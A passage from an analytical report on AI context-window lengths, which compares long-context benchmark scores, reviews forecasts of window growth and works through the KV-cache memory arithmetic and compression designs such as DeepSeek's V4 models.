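CodingFleet lists a score of 16.4% at a million tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model to which Epoch gave an 80% length of 877,000. Google's best score in the table, from a year later, is more than three times as high. Gemini 3.6 Flash builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash and has the same million-token window, but it scores twice as high at full length, so Google DeepMind made this improvement without a new base model.

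The 54.0% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's scores, because OpenAI averages over conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, while Google's figure is for the full million, where the task is hardest. The two companies also use different versions of the test. Still, Gemini 3.6 Flash gets nearly half the answers wrong at a length that fits in its window, and no plausible difference in method would explain the whole gap between it and Astra.

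No fixed share of the advertised window fits this record, including the 50% to 65% that CodingFleet also repeats as a rule of thumb for what models can reliably use. With eight needles and an 80% threshold, GPT-5.4 could use about an eighth of its window, and six months later GPT-6 Astra could use nearly all of its own.

### Four million tokens

Subquadratic, a company outside the largest laboratories, has also released a model with a longer window. Its SubQ Savant, released on 2 December 2026, accepts 4 million tokens. Savant uses sparse attention, in which the model relates each token to a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. According to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), the company trained it directly on sequences of several million tokens.

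Savant scores 92.6% at 4 million tokens on RULER, a set of 13 tasks in which a model must find or tally information in a long input. On those tasks, its usable length is about four times the window of any current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But the score is an average, so Savant could be near-perfect on twelve tasks and fail almost completely on the other.

Apart from its length, RULER is also fairly easy for current models. In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, nrehiew points out that RULER draws on SQuAD v2, a 2018 set of reading-comprehension questions that leading models have effectively mastered, and pads the relevant material with irrelevant text. RULER therefore measures whether a model can still do an easy task when the input is very long.

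Savant's results on harder tasks are for shorter inputs. Subquadratic reports that Savant scores 84.5% on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning across several documents, compared with 84.2% for GPT-6 Luna, 82.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 81.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku has a window of a million tokens, so this comparison can't show how Savant performs with four million. Savant scores 68% on LongBench v2, whose inputs range from 8,000 to 2 million tokens, but Subquadratic gives no scores for rival models on that test. Subquadratic's comparison also omits MRCR with eight needles, the test on which the flagships have improved most. The evidence for Savant above 2 million tokens therefore comes from retrieval and tallying tasks.

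### What retrieval scores leave out

Retrieval tests usually give the model an exact description of what to find. A lawyer who asks whether anything in a thousand pages contradicts a certain clause can't give one, because the contradiction may use none of the clause's words.

NoLiMa, a test from Adobe Research, removes the words that the question shares with the planted sentence. In nrehiew's example, the planted sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, most models fell below half of their short-input score, according to CodingFleet, and GPT-4.1's effective length was 16,000 tokens, despite its million-token window. These results show how much the task affects the length a model can use, but GPT-4.1 dates from April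 2025, so they don't show how well current flagships do.

Chroma tried to separate the effect of input length from that of task difficulty. It kept each task simple while varying the length of the input, how closely the needle's meaning matched the question, and the text around the needle. In one task the model only had to copy a series of repeated words. Accuracy still declined as inputs grew, so length itself can cause errors even when a task requires almost no reasoning.

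GraphWalks tests something closer to reasoning. The input is a long list of links between points in a network. In the "parents" version, the model must name every point that links to a given one. In the harder "BFS" version, it starts at one point and follows links outward for a set number of steps, so each step depends on finding the right links in the previous one.

| Model | BFS, 1M tokens | Parents, 1M tokens |
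|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 40% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.1% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.4% | 97.5% |

The first two rows come from CodingFleet and the others from Agentpedia's account of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion reports a score of 74.3% on the BFS version for Mythos Preview, an earlier model. If the scores are comparable, accuracy on the harder version roughly doubled between February and June 2026. By then Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, scored just under 80% at a million tokens, so models have been catching up on multi-step tasks too. But its accuracy was still lower at that length than at 256,000 tokens, where it scored 91.1% on the same task.

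Even GraphWalks is artificial, because every link is stated outright and the task specifies from the start which ones will matter. The AA-LCR scores are perhaps a better guide to ordinary work with documents. The models that Subquadratic compared on that test, mostly mid-sized and small ones, answered between 72% and 85% of questions correctly on inputs well within the lengths they accept. Some of their errors may be reasoning errors that they would also make on shorter inputs.

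Long agent tasks, in which a model works for hours with tools, test even more abilities at once. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused "across millions of tokens" and improves its work by using its own notes. Its window is a million tokens, so it can see only part of such a job at once. Its success therefore depends on what it wrote down as well as on how well it reads a full window.

Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business through a long series of decisions, has the same complication. In a correction to the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic (2026) states that the model did best at its "high" effort setting, not at the maximum. The extra reasoning at maximum effort may have filled the window faster or led to worse business decisions, and a score for the whole task can't distinguish between the two. Such results help in deciding whether to trust a model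 with a long job, but they can't be converted into a usable length.

For a model like Astra, only the size of the window now limits retrieval, so longer usable lengths will require a longer window. On tasks that depend on meaning, many linked steps or a whole set of documents, developers can still improve performance within the million tokens they already offer. The jump from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash suggests that they can do much of this through training, without needing memory for a larger KV cache.

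## The competing forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Forecasters disagree about whether context windows will grow far beyond a million tokens, and some expect their size to matter less over time. Forecasts of a plateau have been accurate so far. A forecast of yearly doubling also came close for OpenAI's models, but the rapid growth of 2023 and early 2024 did not continue.

### Growth continues or resumes

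Epoch AI makes the most detailed case for longer windows. Its essay argues mainly that a model with 10 billion tokens of usable context could keep learning on the job from a long record of its own work. If text and audio were enough to capture that work, about 40 million tokens might hold months of experience. Screen recordings take many more tokens, so 10 billion would hold only about eight months of them.

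Epoch estimated growth at 30x a year and argued that these effects could arrive very soon if growth continued "even at a fraction of this pace". The table shows how long it would take to reach those lengths from a million tokens at different growth rates.

| Growth factor per year | Years to 40 million tokens | Years to 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30x | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10x | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 3x | 3.4 | 8.4 |
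| 2x | 5.3 | 13.3 |

If context windows grow 3x a year from June 2025, they will reach 40 million tokens in late 2028 and 10 billion in late 2033. "Very soon" is therefore a fair description for a model that learns from text and audio, but optimistic for one that learns from watching a screen.

Epoch also thinks laboratories have their own reasons to want long contexts. In reinforcement learning, models attempt tasks many times, and a longer context allows longer attempts. Longer contexts also help models check long answers and create practice tasks for further training. A laboratory that wants to train a model for jobs lasting weeks may need long contexts even if few customers would pay for them.

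Epoch acknowledges that such long runs could be slow and expensive, and would also slow down research. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says experiments are much harder to iterate on when a model takes three hours to respond, and thinks this may be the "strongest case for long timelines". Epoch replies that the bottlenecks "don't seem insurmountable".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the company's developer conference in October 2024 that he expected 10 million tokens of "very fast and accurate context" within months, in an interview transcribed by Latent Space. He thought 10 trillion tokens, enough for every piece of data a person has ever seen, would take research breakthroughs, but he still expected "infinite context" in less than a decade.

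Altman also reportedly forecast, at an OpenAI town hall in January 2026, that context windows would become 100 times longer. The report comes from Latent Space, whose editor, Shawn Wang, attended the event. Latent Space's *Sam Altman's AI Combinator* (2026) includes a question he asked Altman there. But Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), a detailed summary of the session, doesn't mention longer windows. It says Altman predicted that intelligence at the level of GPT-5.2 would cost at least 100 times less by the end of 2027, and it mentions users who want answers at 100 times the speed. The summary may omit a remark about windows, or Latent Space may have confused length with cost.

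Even if Latent Space is right, the forecast is hard to score because it has no date and its starting point is unclear. GPT-5.2 had a window of 400,000 tokens at the time, so "100 times longer" could mean 40 million tokens, or 100 million if Altman meant the longest flagship windows.

A hundredfold fall in cost would make longer windows more practical in any case. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, so a 100-million-token request would cost $1,000 at that rate. After a hundredfold price cut, it would cost $10, the same as filling the model's window today.

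### Windows stay near a million

In March 2026, Latent Space cited Altman's remark and disagreed, writing that it was "willing to bet" that windows would not go meaningfully above a million tokens in the next two years. It argued that a shortage of memory chips leaves too little room to hold so much context for so many users.

The bet grew out of a podcast conversation with Doug O'Laughlin, a chip industry analyst. There swyx went much further, saying that a million tokens would be the limit for "five years, 10 years pretty much". O'Laughlin replied "probably", but thought supply would probably respond eventually. In the meantime, he suggested, companies might give free users a thousand tokens and charge a hundred times more for a million, which would be "like a mansion". Swyx coined the term "context rationing" for this.

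Companies do ration context to some extent. Google gives free users of its Gemini app a much smaller window than users on its more expensive plans. But Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long inputs in the same week as the bet. So the shortage had not made a million tokens a luxury, though that doesn't mean Anthropic could have offered 10 million.

Kai Williams, a journalist, also expected a plateau. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), he gave 80% odds that frontier models' context windows would stay around a million tokens through 2026. He argued that longer windows run into limits of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and thought smaller windows were cheaper and just as effective for most tasks. He made a partial exception for coding models, which might get longer windows because reading a whole code base at once is useful.

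The two arguments for a plateau would fail under different conditions. If chip makers produced much more memory, Latent Space's main reason would no longer apply, but Williams could still argue that most tasks don't need the extra length. If users wanted to work with 10 million tokens at a time, Williams's argument would weaken and the memory shortage would matter more.

### The number loses importance

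A guest forecaster at Understanding AI agreed with Williams's prediction for a different reason, saying that investing in "managing contexts" that reach a million tokens was becoming more effective. An agent can save results to files, bring back only what it needs and summarise the rest. If that works well enough, the size of the window is a poor measure of how much information the agent can use.

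Some early evidence supports this. Latent Space reports that IBM researchers extracted reusable tips from an agent's records of past attempts. With the tips, the agent completed 73.2% of tasks on the AppWorld benchmark, up from 69.6%. On a stricter measure, its score rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. The tips take up much less of the window than the full records, and the agent can benefit from past attempts without rereading those records.

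Altman is also hard to assign to one camp. He told Big Technology that AI would be able to remember every word a person had ever said and every document they had written, which he called "infinite, perfect memory". The Independent reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was working towards it in 2026. In October 2024, Altman had described much the same goal as a context of 10 trillion tokens.

Calling it memory matters in practice because a system can store memories outside the window. Epoch estimates that a person's reading and thinking amount to roughly 100,000 tokens a day. At that rate, the maximum input of 922,000 tokens that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra would hold about nine days, and eighty years would take nearly 3 billion tokens. Unless windows become about 3,000 times larger, an assistant that remembers a whole life will have to store almost all of it outside the window and retrieve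 the relevant parts.

This view is compatible with both growth and a plateau in window lengths, so we can't test it by tracking them. A better test would be whether an agent with a million-token window and good notes can do long jobs as well as one with the whole history in its window.

### How earlier forecasts fared

The earliest of these forecasts is from 2023. In *A Tectonic Shift in AI*, Davis reports that Altman said a chip shortage was holding back even the 32,000-token version of GPT-4, and that OpenAI still aimed to reach between 100,000 and a million tokens within the year. Davis's account is second-hand and loosely worded, but if this reading is right, OpenAI met the goal in November, when it launched GPT-4 Turbo with a 128,000-token context window.

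That is near the bottom of a tenfold range, so it was not a very demanding forecast. Altman reportedly said that going beyond the range would take a significant research breakthrough. Three years later, OpenAI's flagship window is only 5% above the top of the range.

In *The Context Length Observation*, Rickard looked for a rule like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He listed OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to the 128,000-token version of GPT-4 and concluded that context length had doubled every year on average, but he then proposed a rule of doubling every two years. The first and last models on his list imply a doubling about every eight months. Starting from 128,000 tokens in November 2023, doubling every two years would give about 360,000 tokens in November 2026, doubling every year would give about 1 million, and doubling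 every eight months would give about 2.9 million.

| Doubling time | Projected window, November 2026 (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Two years (the rule he proposed) | 362,000 |
| One year (the average he reported) | 1,024,000 |
| Eight months (his endpoints) | 2,700,000 |

OpenAI's actual window is 1,050,000 tokens, so the yearly doubling was off by less than 3%, while his proposed rule predicted just over a third of the actual figure. Some of that accuracy is luck, because OpenAI's window rose and fell along the way. The yearly doubling is also much less accurate when compared with the longest window from any developer, Llama 4 Scout's 10 million tokens.

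Altman's 2024 forecast did worse. He predicted 10 million fast and accurate tokens within months, but more than two years later, no flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google accepts that many. Meta advertised that length for Llama 4 Scout six months after he spoke, but the model was far from accurate on inputs that long. His longer-term forecast has until October 2034 to come true. If "infinite" means the 10 trillion tokens he mentioned, OpenAI's window would have to grow by nearly 8x a year from now.

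The forecasting site Metaculus (2023) has a question on when anyone will be able to use a model with at least 5 million tokens for free. In February 2025 the median answer was 6 April 2025. Meta released Llama 4 Scout for free download within days of that date, so the median appears to have been very accurate. However, there were only ten forecasters, and some had probably not updated their answers for a long time, since the group still gave a 12.4% chance to dates before 2 January 2024, more than a year in the past.

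By October 2025 the Metaculus estimate, based on twelve forecasters, had moved to 30 January 2026, so they evidently didn't think Scout had settled the question. That date has now passed too. The earlier median was almost exactly right if Scout counts, but both dates were too early if the question requires a leading laboratory's flagship.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Williams's forecast of the ceiling on context windows has held, as all three laboratories' flagships have windows of about a million tokens. He also expected windows to stay "fairly constant", but only Google's did. OpenAI's window has since grown to 2.6 times its earlier size and Anthropic's default to five times, both toward that ceiling.

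Latent Space's bet runs until March 2028 and is holding after nine months, but its terms are vague. It can't cover every model, because Scout already had a 10-million-token window when Latent Space made the bet. Even for flagships, "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. If Google returned to the 2 million tokens it offered in 2024, it would double the current window without exceeding its own record.

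### Carrying 30x a year forward

Epoch's 30x estimate measured past growth and was not a forecast, but the next table shows how it would have fared as one. The table starts from a million tokens in June 2025, applies several growth rates for 17 months, and compares the results with GPT-6 Astra's window in the last column.

| Growth factor per year | Source of the rate | Projected window, November 2026 (tokens) | Multiple of actual flagship window |
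|---|---|---|---|
| 50x | Top of Epoch's 90% interval | 255 million | 243 |
| 30x | Epoch's estimate | 124 million | 118 |
| 10x | Bottom of Epoch's 90% interval | 26 million | 25 |
| 3.4x | Refit to models from 23 May 2024 on | 5.7 million | 5.4 |
| 3.0x | Average flagship growth, June 2018 to June 2025 | 4.6 million | 4.4 |
| 1.3x | Same refit, without Llama 4 Scout | 1.5 million | 1.4 |

Every rate in the table was too high for the flagships. The 30x extrapolation is still too high if we use a different model. Scout accepts 10 million tokens, less than half of even the 10x projection, and it came out before the starting date. Subquadratic's Savant accepts only 4 million.

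Even the bottom of Epoch's interval missed by a factor of 25, because the interval covers uncertainty about how steep past growth was, but not the possibility that growth would stop. The data already showed signs of a stop by June 2025, and a line fitted only to the previous year's models, excluding Scout, would have been off by just 40%.

The result is also a problem for Epoch's broader argument, though a smaller one. Epoch said that large effects would follow if growth continued at a fraction of its past pace, and flagship windows have hardly grown since. But the essay also relied on models getting better at using their contexts, and they have. GPT-6 Astra can retrieve passages from nearly all of its window.

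### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to five points.

- Memory: swyx regards it as a physical limit that software "can never surmount", whereas O'Laughlin expects supply to respond eventually. Much depends on how quickly that happens and on how far designers can shrink the KV cache for each token.
- Cost and delay: Epoch expects better hardware and algorithms to make very long inputs affordable. Williams expects shorter windows to remain the cheaper choice for most work, in which case a laboratory could build a longer window and still decide not to sell it.
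- Training data: a model has to learn to use long inputs, and long documents are scarce. Rickard notes that most documents in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, have fewer than 2,000 tokens. Epoch hopes that reinforcement learning on long tasks can provide much of the training that documents can't.
- Demand: Altman said in 2024 that long context had seen "weirdly less usage" than he expected. Epoch thinks agents and reinforcement learning will create demand that ordinary chat did not.
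- Learning after release: for Epoch, a longer window is one way to let a model keep learning. If models can instead learn by changing their weights or by keeping good notes, one of the strongest reasons to build a 100-million-token window disappears.

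## Will memory stop the growth?

Memory alone probably won't keep context windows at a million tokens. In a conventional design, the KV cache for a million tokens is larger than the memory of an AI chip, and the fast high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on those chips is scarce. But designers have cut the cache each token needs by far more than most forecasts of a plateau allow for. DeepSeek's most compact model stores the cache for a million tokens in less than a gigabyte.

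### How large the cache gets

The size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is for the key and the value. A layer is one stage of the model's processing, and in a conventional model every layer keeps its own cache. Each layer has several attention heads, which search the text in parallel for different connections. A key-value head is one set of keys and values used in these searches, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

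A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of memory, or about 0.33 megabytes, for each token of context. A million tokens need about 330 gigabytes, and 10 million need about 3.3 terabytes.

Nvidia's GB200 has 192 GB of HBM per chip, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). The cache for a 1-million-token request would therefore fill 1.7 chips, and the cache for a 10-million-token request would fill 17. These figures leave out the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which also have to be in HBM. Nvidia plans 1,024 GB for a later chip, Rubin Ultra, enough to hold the cache for about 3 million tokens.

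Serving many users makes the problem worse, because they can share one copy of the weights but each conversation needs its own cache:

users at once = (HBM − weights) / (cache per token × tokens per user)

Suppose a server has eight chips with 192 GB of memory each, and the model's weights take up 140 GB. The server can then handle 426 users at once if each has 10,000 tokens, 42 if each has 100,000, and 4 if each has a million. It can't serve anyone with 10 million. A company that offers long windows on this model gives up about a hundred ordinary users, with 10,000 tokens each, for every user who fills a million.

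The chip also has to read the whole cache for every token it writes. A GB200 chip reads 8 terabytes a second, so reading a 330 GB cache once takes about 41 milliseconds of one chip's reading time. Patel and colleagues say providers have coped with long contexts partly by serving fewer users at a time, which raises the cost per user.

### Storing less for each token

Most ways of shrinking the cache reduce one of the numbers in the formula. The oldest widely used method is sharing key-value heads, which the example already includes. If the model had 64 attention heads and each kept its own keys and values, a million tokens would need 2.6 TB. If each group of eight heads shares one set, that falls to 330 GB. Each head still compares the current token with every earlier one, so the amount of attention computation stays the same. However, the heads in a group must use the same keys, which makes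 them less able to specialise.

Compressing the keys and values saves even more memory. The model stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, and all the heads share it. The 80-layer example stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, counting both keys and values. DeepSeek's V4 models use entries of 512 numbers that serve as both key and value. Entries of that size would cut the example's memory from 330 GB to 82 GB. Compression doesn't reduce the number of comparisons either, and the model loses any detail that doesn't fit into the shorter list.

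Lower precision reduces the bytes per number. Going from 2 bytes to 1 halves the cache, and going to half a byte halves it again. DeepSeek's V4 stores most of each cache entry in 1-byte numbers. V4.1-Flash uses 4-bit (half-byte) numbers, with each group of 16 sharing a scale that restores their approximate size. The chip converts them back before it calculates attention, so the 4-bit format saves storage but no arithmetic. DeepSeek found only a marginal loss of quality, but it kept the cache for the most recent tokens at 1 byte per number because those entries are more sensitive to rounding.

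### Keeping the full cache in fewer layers

A layer with a sliding window looks only at recent tokens and discards the cache for the rest. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes the Olmo 3 design, in which three layers with a 4,096-token window alternate with one full-attention layer. At a million tokens, the three sliding-window layers together cache about 1% as much as the full-attention layer. Sliding windows also reduce attention computation, because the number of comparisons per token stops growing once the window is full. However, information from further back can reach these layers only through the full-attention layers between them.

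A fixed-size state replaces the growing cache with a table of numbers that never gets larger. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses a version called Gated DeltaNet. For each new token, the layer fades the old table slightly, looks up what it already holds under the token's key, and compares that with the new value. It then writes only the difference. In symbols, the table S becomes

αS + βk(v − αSᵀk)ᵀ

where k and v are the new token's key and value, α sets how much of the old table survives, and β sets how strongly to write the correction. In Qwen3.5, each table has 128 × 128 entries, whether the model has read a thousand tokens or a million.

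The work per token is constant too, so reading a text takes time proportional to its length instead of the square of its length. But recall is no longer exact, because a table of fixed size can't keep a million entries separate. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that simple versions retrieve less well from long inputs than full attention does, which is why recent models mix the two.

The most common mixture in 2026 was about three fixed-state layers to one full-attention layer, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams reached that ratio independently. A one-to-one mixture wastes memory, while a seven-to-one mixture loses recall. Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 69 fixed-state layers and 24 full-attention layers, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, used full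 attention with compressed keys and values in all 61 layers (LMSYS, 2026).

In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Alibaba tested how the mixture affects quality by training three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text. Across nine benchmarks, full attention averaged 49.9%, a three-to-one mixture with sliding windows 51.2%, and one with fixed-size states 53.8%. So the mixture improved general ability, if anything. But the researchers trained the models on sequences of at most 32,000 tokens, and none of the benchmarks tests long inputs, so the results don't rule out worse recall at a million tokens.

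A three-to-one mixture also shrinks the cache only once, by a factor of about four. The remaining full-attention layers still keep an entry for every token, so they soon take up most of the cache. At 64,000 tokens they already hold 98.2% of Qwen3.5's cache, according to *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026). Beyond that length, doubling the text still nearly doubles the cache.

### Saving work without saving memory

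Sparse attention, which Subquadratic's Savant uses, can make long inputs much faster to process, but it doesn't shrink the cache. The model has to keep every entry because any of them might be relevant to a later token.

In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, a small index scores earlier text in blocks of four tokens, and the main attention step reads only the 512 highest-scoring blocks, plus any tokens at the end that don't yet fill a block. At a million tokens, this makes attention 7.6 times as fast when the model processes its input and 4.9 times as fast when it generates output. These figures cover only the attention step, so the model as a whole speeds up less.

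The risk is that the index misses a relevant passage, but in Alibaba's test sparse attention did no harm at long lengths. On MRCR with eight needles, it scored 26.4% at a million tokens, compared with 20.7% for full attention. At 128,000 tokens, full attention was slightly ahead, 97.1% to 96.0%. Both versions scored at least 93% at 256,000 tokens, the sequence length Alibaba used to train the sparse version, but below 41% at 512,000. For this model, a lack of training at longer lengths seems a likelier cause of the drop than a lack of memory.

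A smaller cache does not always make a model faster. In tests for the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), a mixture that summarises older text used 6.47 GB at 128,000 tokens, compared with 18.6 GB for full attention, and generated text 2.3 times as fast. But a mixture with sliding windows generated text at 73% of full attention's speed, and one with a form of linear attention at 81%.

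### DeepSeek's 890 bytes

DeepSeek has combined nearly all of these methods. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 27% as much computation per token. The savings come mainly from merging tokens. Some layers combine the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one and attend to only some of the merged entries, while others combine every 128. A sliding window keeps the last 128 tokens unmerged to preserve recent detail.

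*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further cut to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's figure. Two of the model's 40 layers use only a sliding window. Of the other 38, four create a full-length cache and the rest reuse it. Three of the four merge each pair of tokens into one entry and the fourth keeps an entry for every token, so a token needs 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries on average. Each entry takes 288 bytes for 512 four-bit numbers and their scales, plus 68 bytes for the index used to find it. At 356 bytes each, 2.5 entries take 890 bytes.

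The table compares the cache size that several designs need for a million tokens. The figures for V3.2 and V4 follow from the percentages and dimensions that DeepSeek published. The last column does not account for model weights.

| Design | Cache for 1 million tokens | Tokens that fit in 192 GB |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first model | 389 GB | 0.5 million |
| 80-layer example | 328 GB | 0.6 million |
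| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 50 GB | 4 million |
| Kimi K3 (estimate) | about 25 GB | 8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 GB | 38 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 GB | 54 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 GB | 216 million |

The Kimi K3 estimate comes from *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), which assumes compressed entries of 512 numbers because Moonshot's technical report doesn't give the size. A conventional model of the same depth and width would need about 107 times as much memory. Compressing the entries saves a factor of 28, and using full attention in only 24 of 93 layers saves a further factor of 3.9.

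DeepSeek's memory savings could reduce accuracy in ways its tests don't show. The company warns that the index may select the wrong entries in situations it hasn't tested. On LongBench v2, before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2%, V4-Flash 44.7% and V4-Pro 51.5%. V4.1-Flash scored about the same as V4-Flash with a quarter of the cache, but it also has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained on more text. Those advantages should have raised its score, so they may be hiding a loss from the smaller cache.

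The saving in computation is just as large. Lengthening the input 256-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million, increases the computation V4.1-Flash needs to generate each token by only a quarter.

### Moving the cache to cheaper memory

When a user pauses a long conversation, the system can move the cache from HBM to ordinary server memory or a solid-state drive and load it back once the user returns. The alternative is to delete the cache and process the whole conversation again.

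DeepSeek keeps the full-length cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. It used to store the sliding-window entries there too, and they took up nearly half the space. For V4.1-Flash, it moved them to server memory, where they expire within minutes. If a user returns after that, the model rebuilds them approximately by processing the last 128 tokens again. Exact reconstruction would require processing up to 128 tokens for every layer, and DeepSeek found that the approximation made little difference to the answers. Together with the smaller entries, the move to server memory cut the model's drive storage to an eighth of what V4-Flash needed.

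Offloading helps most with idle conversations. DeepSeek still keeps the full-length cache in HBM while the model is generating text, because the drives are too slow to read for every token. Offloading avoids processing the same text again but doesn't reduce the attention computation for new text.

### How scarce memory is

HBM is made of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, so it competes with standard DRAM for the same factories. Patel and colleagues give a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK Hynix's HBM3 and 0.296 for one of its standard DRAM chips, so each bit of HBM takes up about 1.85 times as much silicon, before counting the stacks that fail in manufacture. Switching a factory from standard DRAM to HBM therefore reduces the world's total supply of memory.

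Memory prices rose steeply from the autumn of 2025. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), published by an investment firm's research arm, reports that by February 2026 DRAM prices had risen by over 600% and prices for flash, the memory in solid-state drives, by over 500%. So the cheaper memory that providers use for offloading has become expensive too. The rise hadn't reversed by August, when Latent Space (2026) quoted a report from the hardware site Tom's Hardware that a 128 GB set of DRAM for PCs cost ten times its lowest price ever.

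AI companies account for much of this demand. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with Samsung and SK Hynix to seek up to 900,000 wafers a month. Wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into memory chips. The reported figure of 40% of world DRAM output is a share of the output expected later in the decade, and a South Korean presidential adviser gave 2029 as the date. 900,000 wafers a month is 69% of what the two companies could make in early 2026. By August 2026, the largest data-centre operators had reportedly reserved almost all DRAM production for 2027. They also run ordinary servers, so not all of this memory will go to AI.

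Burch suspects that OpenAI is buying more than it needs, perhaps to make it harder for people to run models on their own devices. She estimates that a 10-gigawatt data centre would need about 3 million wafers, while the agreement covers 10.8 million a year. But she compares one project's total needs with an annual purchase rate that may not apply until 2029, so the surplus could be for later projects. If she is right, some of the shortage could end quickly once buyers stopped hoarding.

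SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2028 and has sold its output through the end of 2027, though it planned to open a large new factory in February 2027. Meanwhile, the HBM on each Nvidia chip keeps growing about 1.4x a year, from 80 GB on the A100 in 2020 to a planned 1,024 GB on Rubin Ultra in 2027. These figures are per chip, and total output also depends on how many chips Nvidia and its rivals can get memory for.

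### Does scarcity fix the window at a million?

The scarcity argument behind Latent Space's bet depends on each token needing a roughly fixed amount of HBM, so a longer window for one user means fewer users or shorter windows for others. This argument led swyx to think even a doubling was physically impossible.

But the cache per token has shrunk. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needs about one fifty-sixth as much as V3.2, released in late 2025. It could hold 10 million tokens in 8.9 GB, less than a fifth of what V3.2 would need for one million. A shortage of HBM therefore can't explain why DeepSeek's window stopped at a million tokens.

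Patel and colleagues give the pessimists a better argument. They observe that developers quickly use up any memory that becomes available, with larger models as well as longer contexts, so memory soon becomes the bottleneck again. The same can happen to memory freed by a better design. When DeepSeek cut the cache by a factor of four between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, it kept the window at a million tokens and used the saving to make the model cheaper to run.

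Whether windows can grow therefore depends on three rates:

growth in length = growth in HBM × fall in cache per token / growth in simultaneous requests

DeepSeek's first model, from late 2023, needed 437 times as much cache per token as V4.1-Flash, so the requirement fell roughly ninefold a year. The table combines that rate, and two slower ones, with different assumptions about demand. It also assumes the HBM available for caches grows 1.5x a year, which is a guess, and that users fill the same share of their windows as before.

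| Fall in cache per token, per year | Growth in simultaneous requests, per year | Possible growth in window length, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3x | 0.5x |
| 4x | 3x | 2x |
| 9x | 3x | 4.5x |
| 4x | 10x | 0.6x |
| 9x | 10x | 1.4x |

Context windows could grow even if requests increased tenfold a year, as long as memory savings continued at DeepSeek's past rate. Without further savings, windows would have to shrink even if requests only tripled each year. The first row is close to what the bet assumes.

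DeepSeek probably can't keep shrinking its cache ninefold every year. It has already gone from 16-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, and only four of its 40 layers still create a full-length cache. Sharing one set of entries across all the layers and merging each pair of tokens would shrink the cache by another factor of five, probably with some loss of recall. To go further, DeepSeek would need to merge more tokens or find a new method.

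Other developers can cut their caches much further than DeepSeek can. A model that needs 25 KB per token, as Kimi K3 probably does, could shrink its cache by a factor of 28 if it matched V4.1-Flash, and DeepSeek has published the design. Adopting it would take a new model or a good deal of retraining, because a model has to learn to work with compressed entries. Across the industry, cache per token looks likely to fall fast enough to outpace demand for another year or two, though not necessarily at DeepSeek. Scarce memory makes longer windows more expensive without limiting their length.

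The largest gap in this evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the designs of their flagship models secret. Epoch AI infers from response times that recent Claude models do much less full attention than GPT models. This is only weak evidence about memory, because sparse attention would produce the same pattern in response times with a cache of any size.

### What would settle it

The most useful number would be the cache per token of a flagship model from one of those three laboratories. At 5 KB or less, a 10-million-token request would need at most 50 GB, which is what V3.2 would use for one million tokens. In that case, something other than memory would have kept the flagships' windows at a million tokens. At 100 KB, the same request would need a terabyte, and the memory shortage would be enough to explain the limit.

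Without that disclosure, the timing of the next increase will help show whether memory is limiting context windows. If a leading laboratory offers several million tokens on its flagship model before HBM supply recovers, better design was enough to get around the shortage. If windows grow only once new factories are producing in volume, around 2028 on SK Hynix's forecast, the pessimists will have been right that memory was the cause but wrong that the limit would last five or ten years. If memory becomes plentiful and flagship models still stop at a million tokens, something other than memory is limiting them.

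## Will cost and delay stop the growth?

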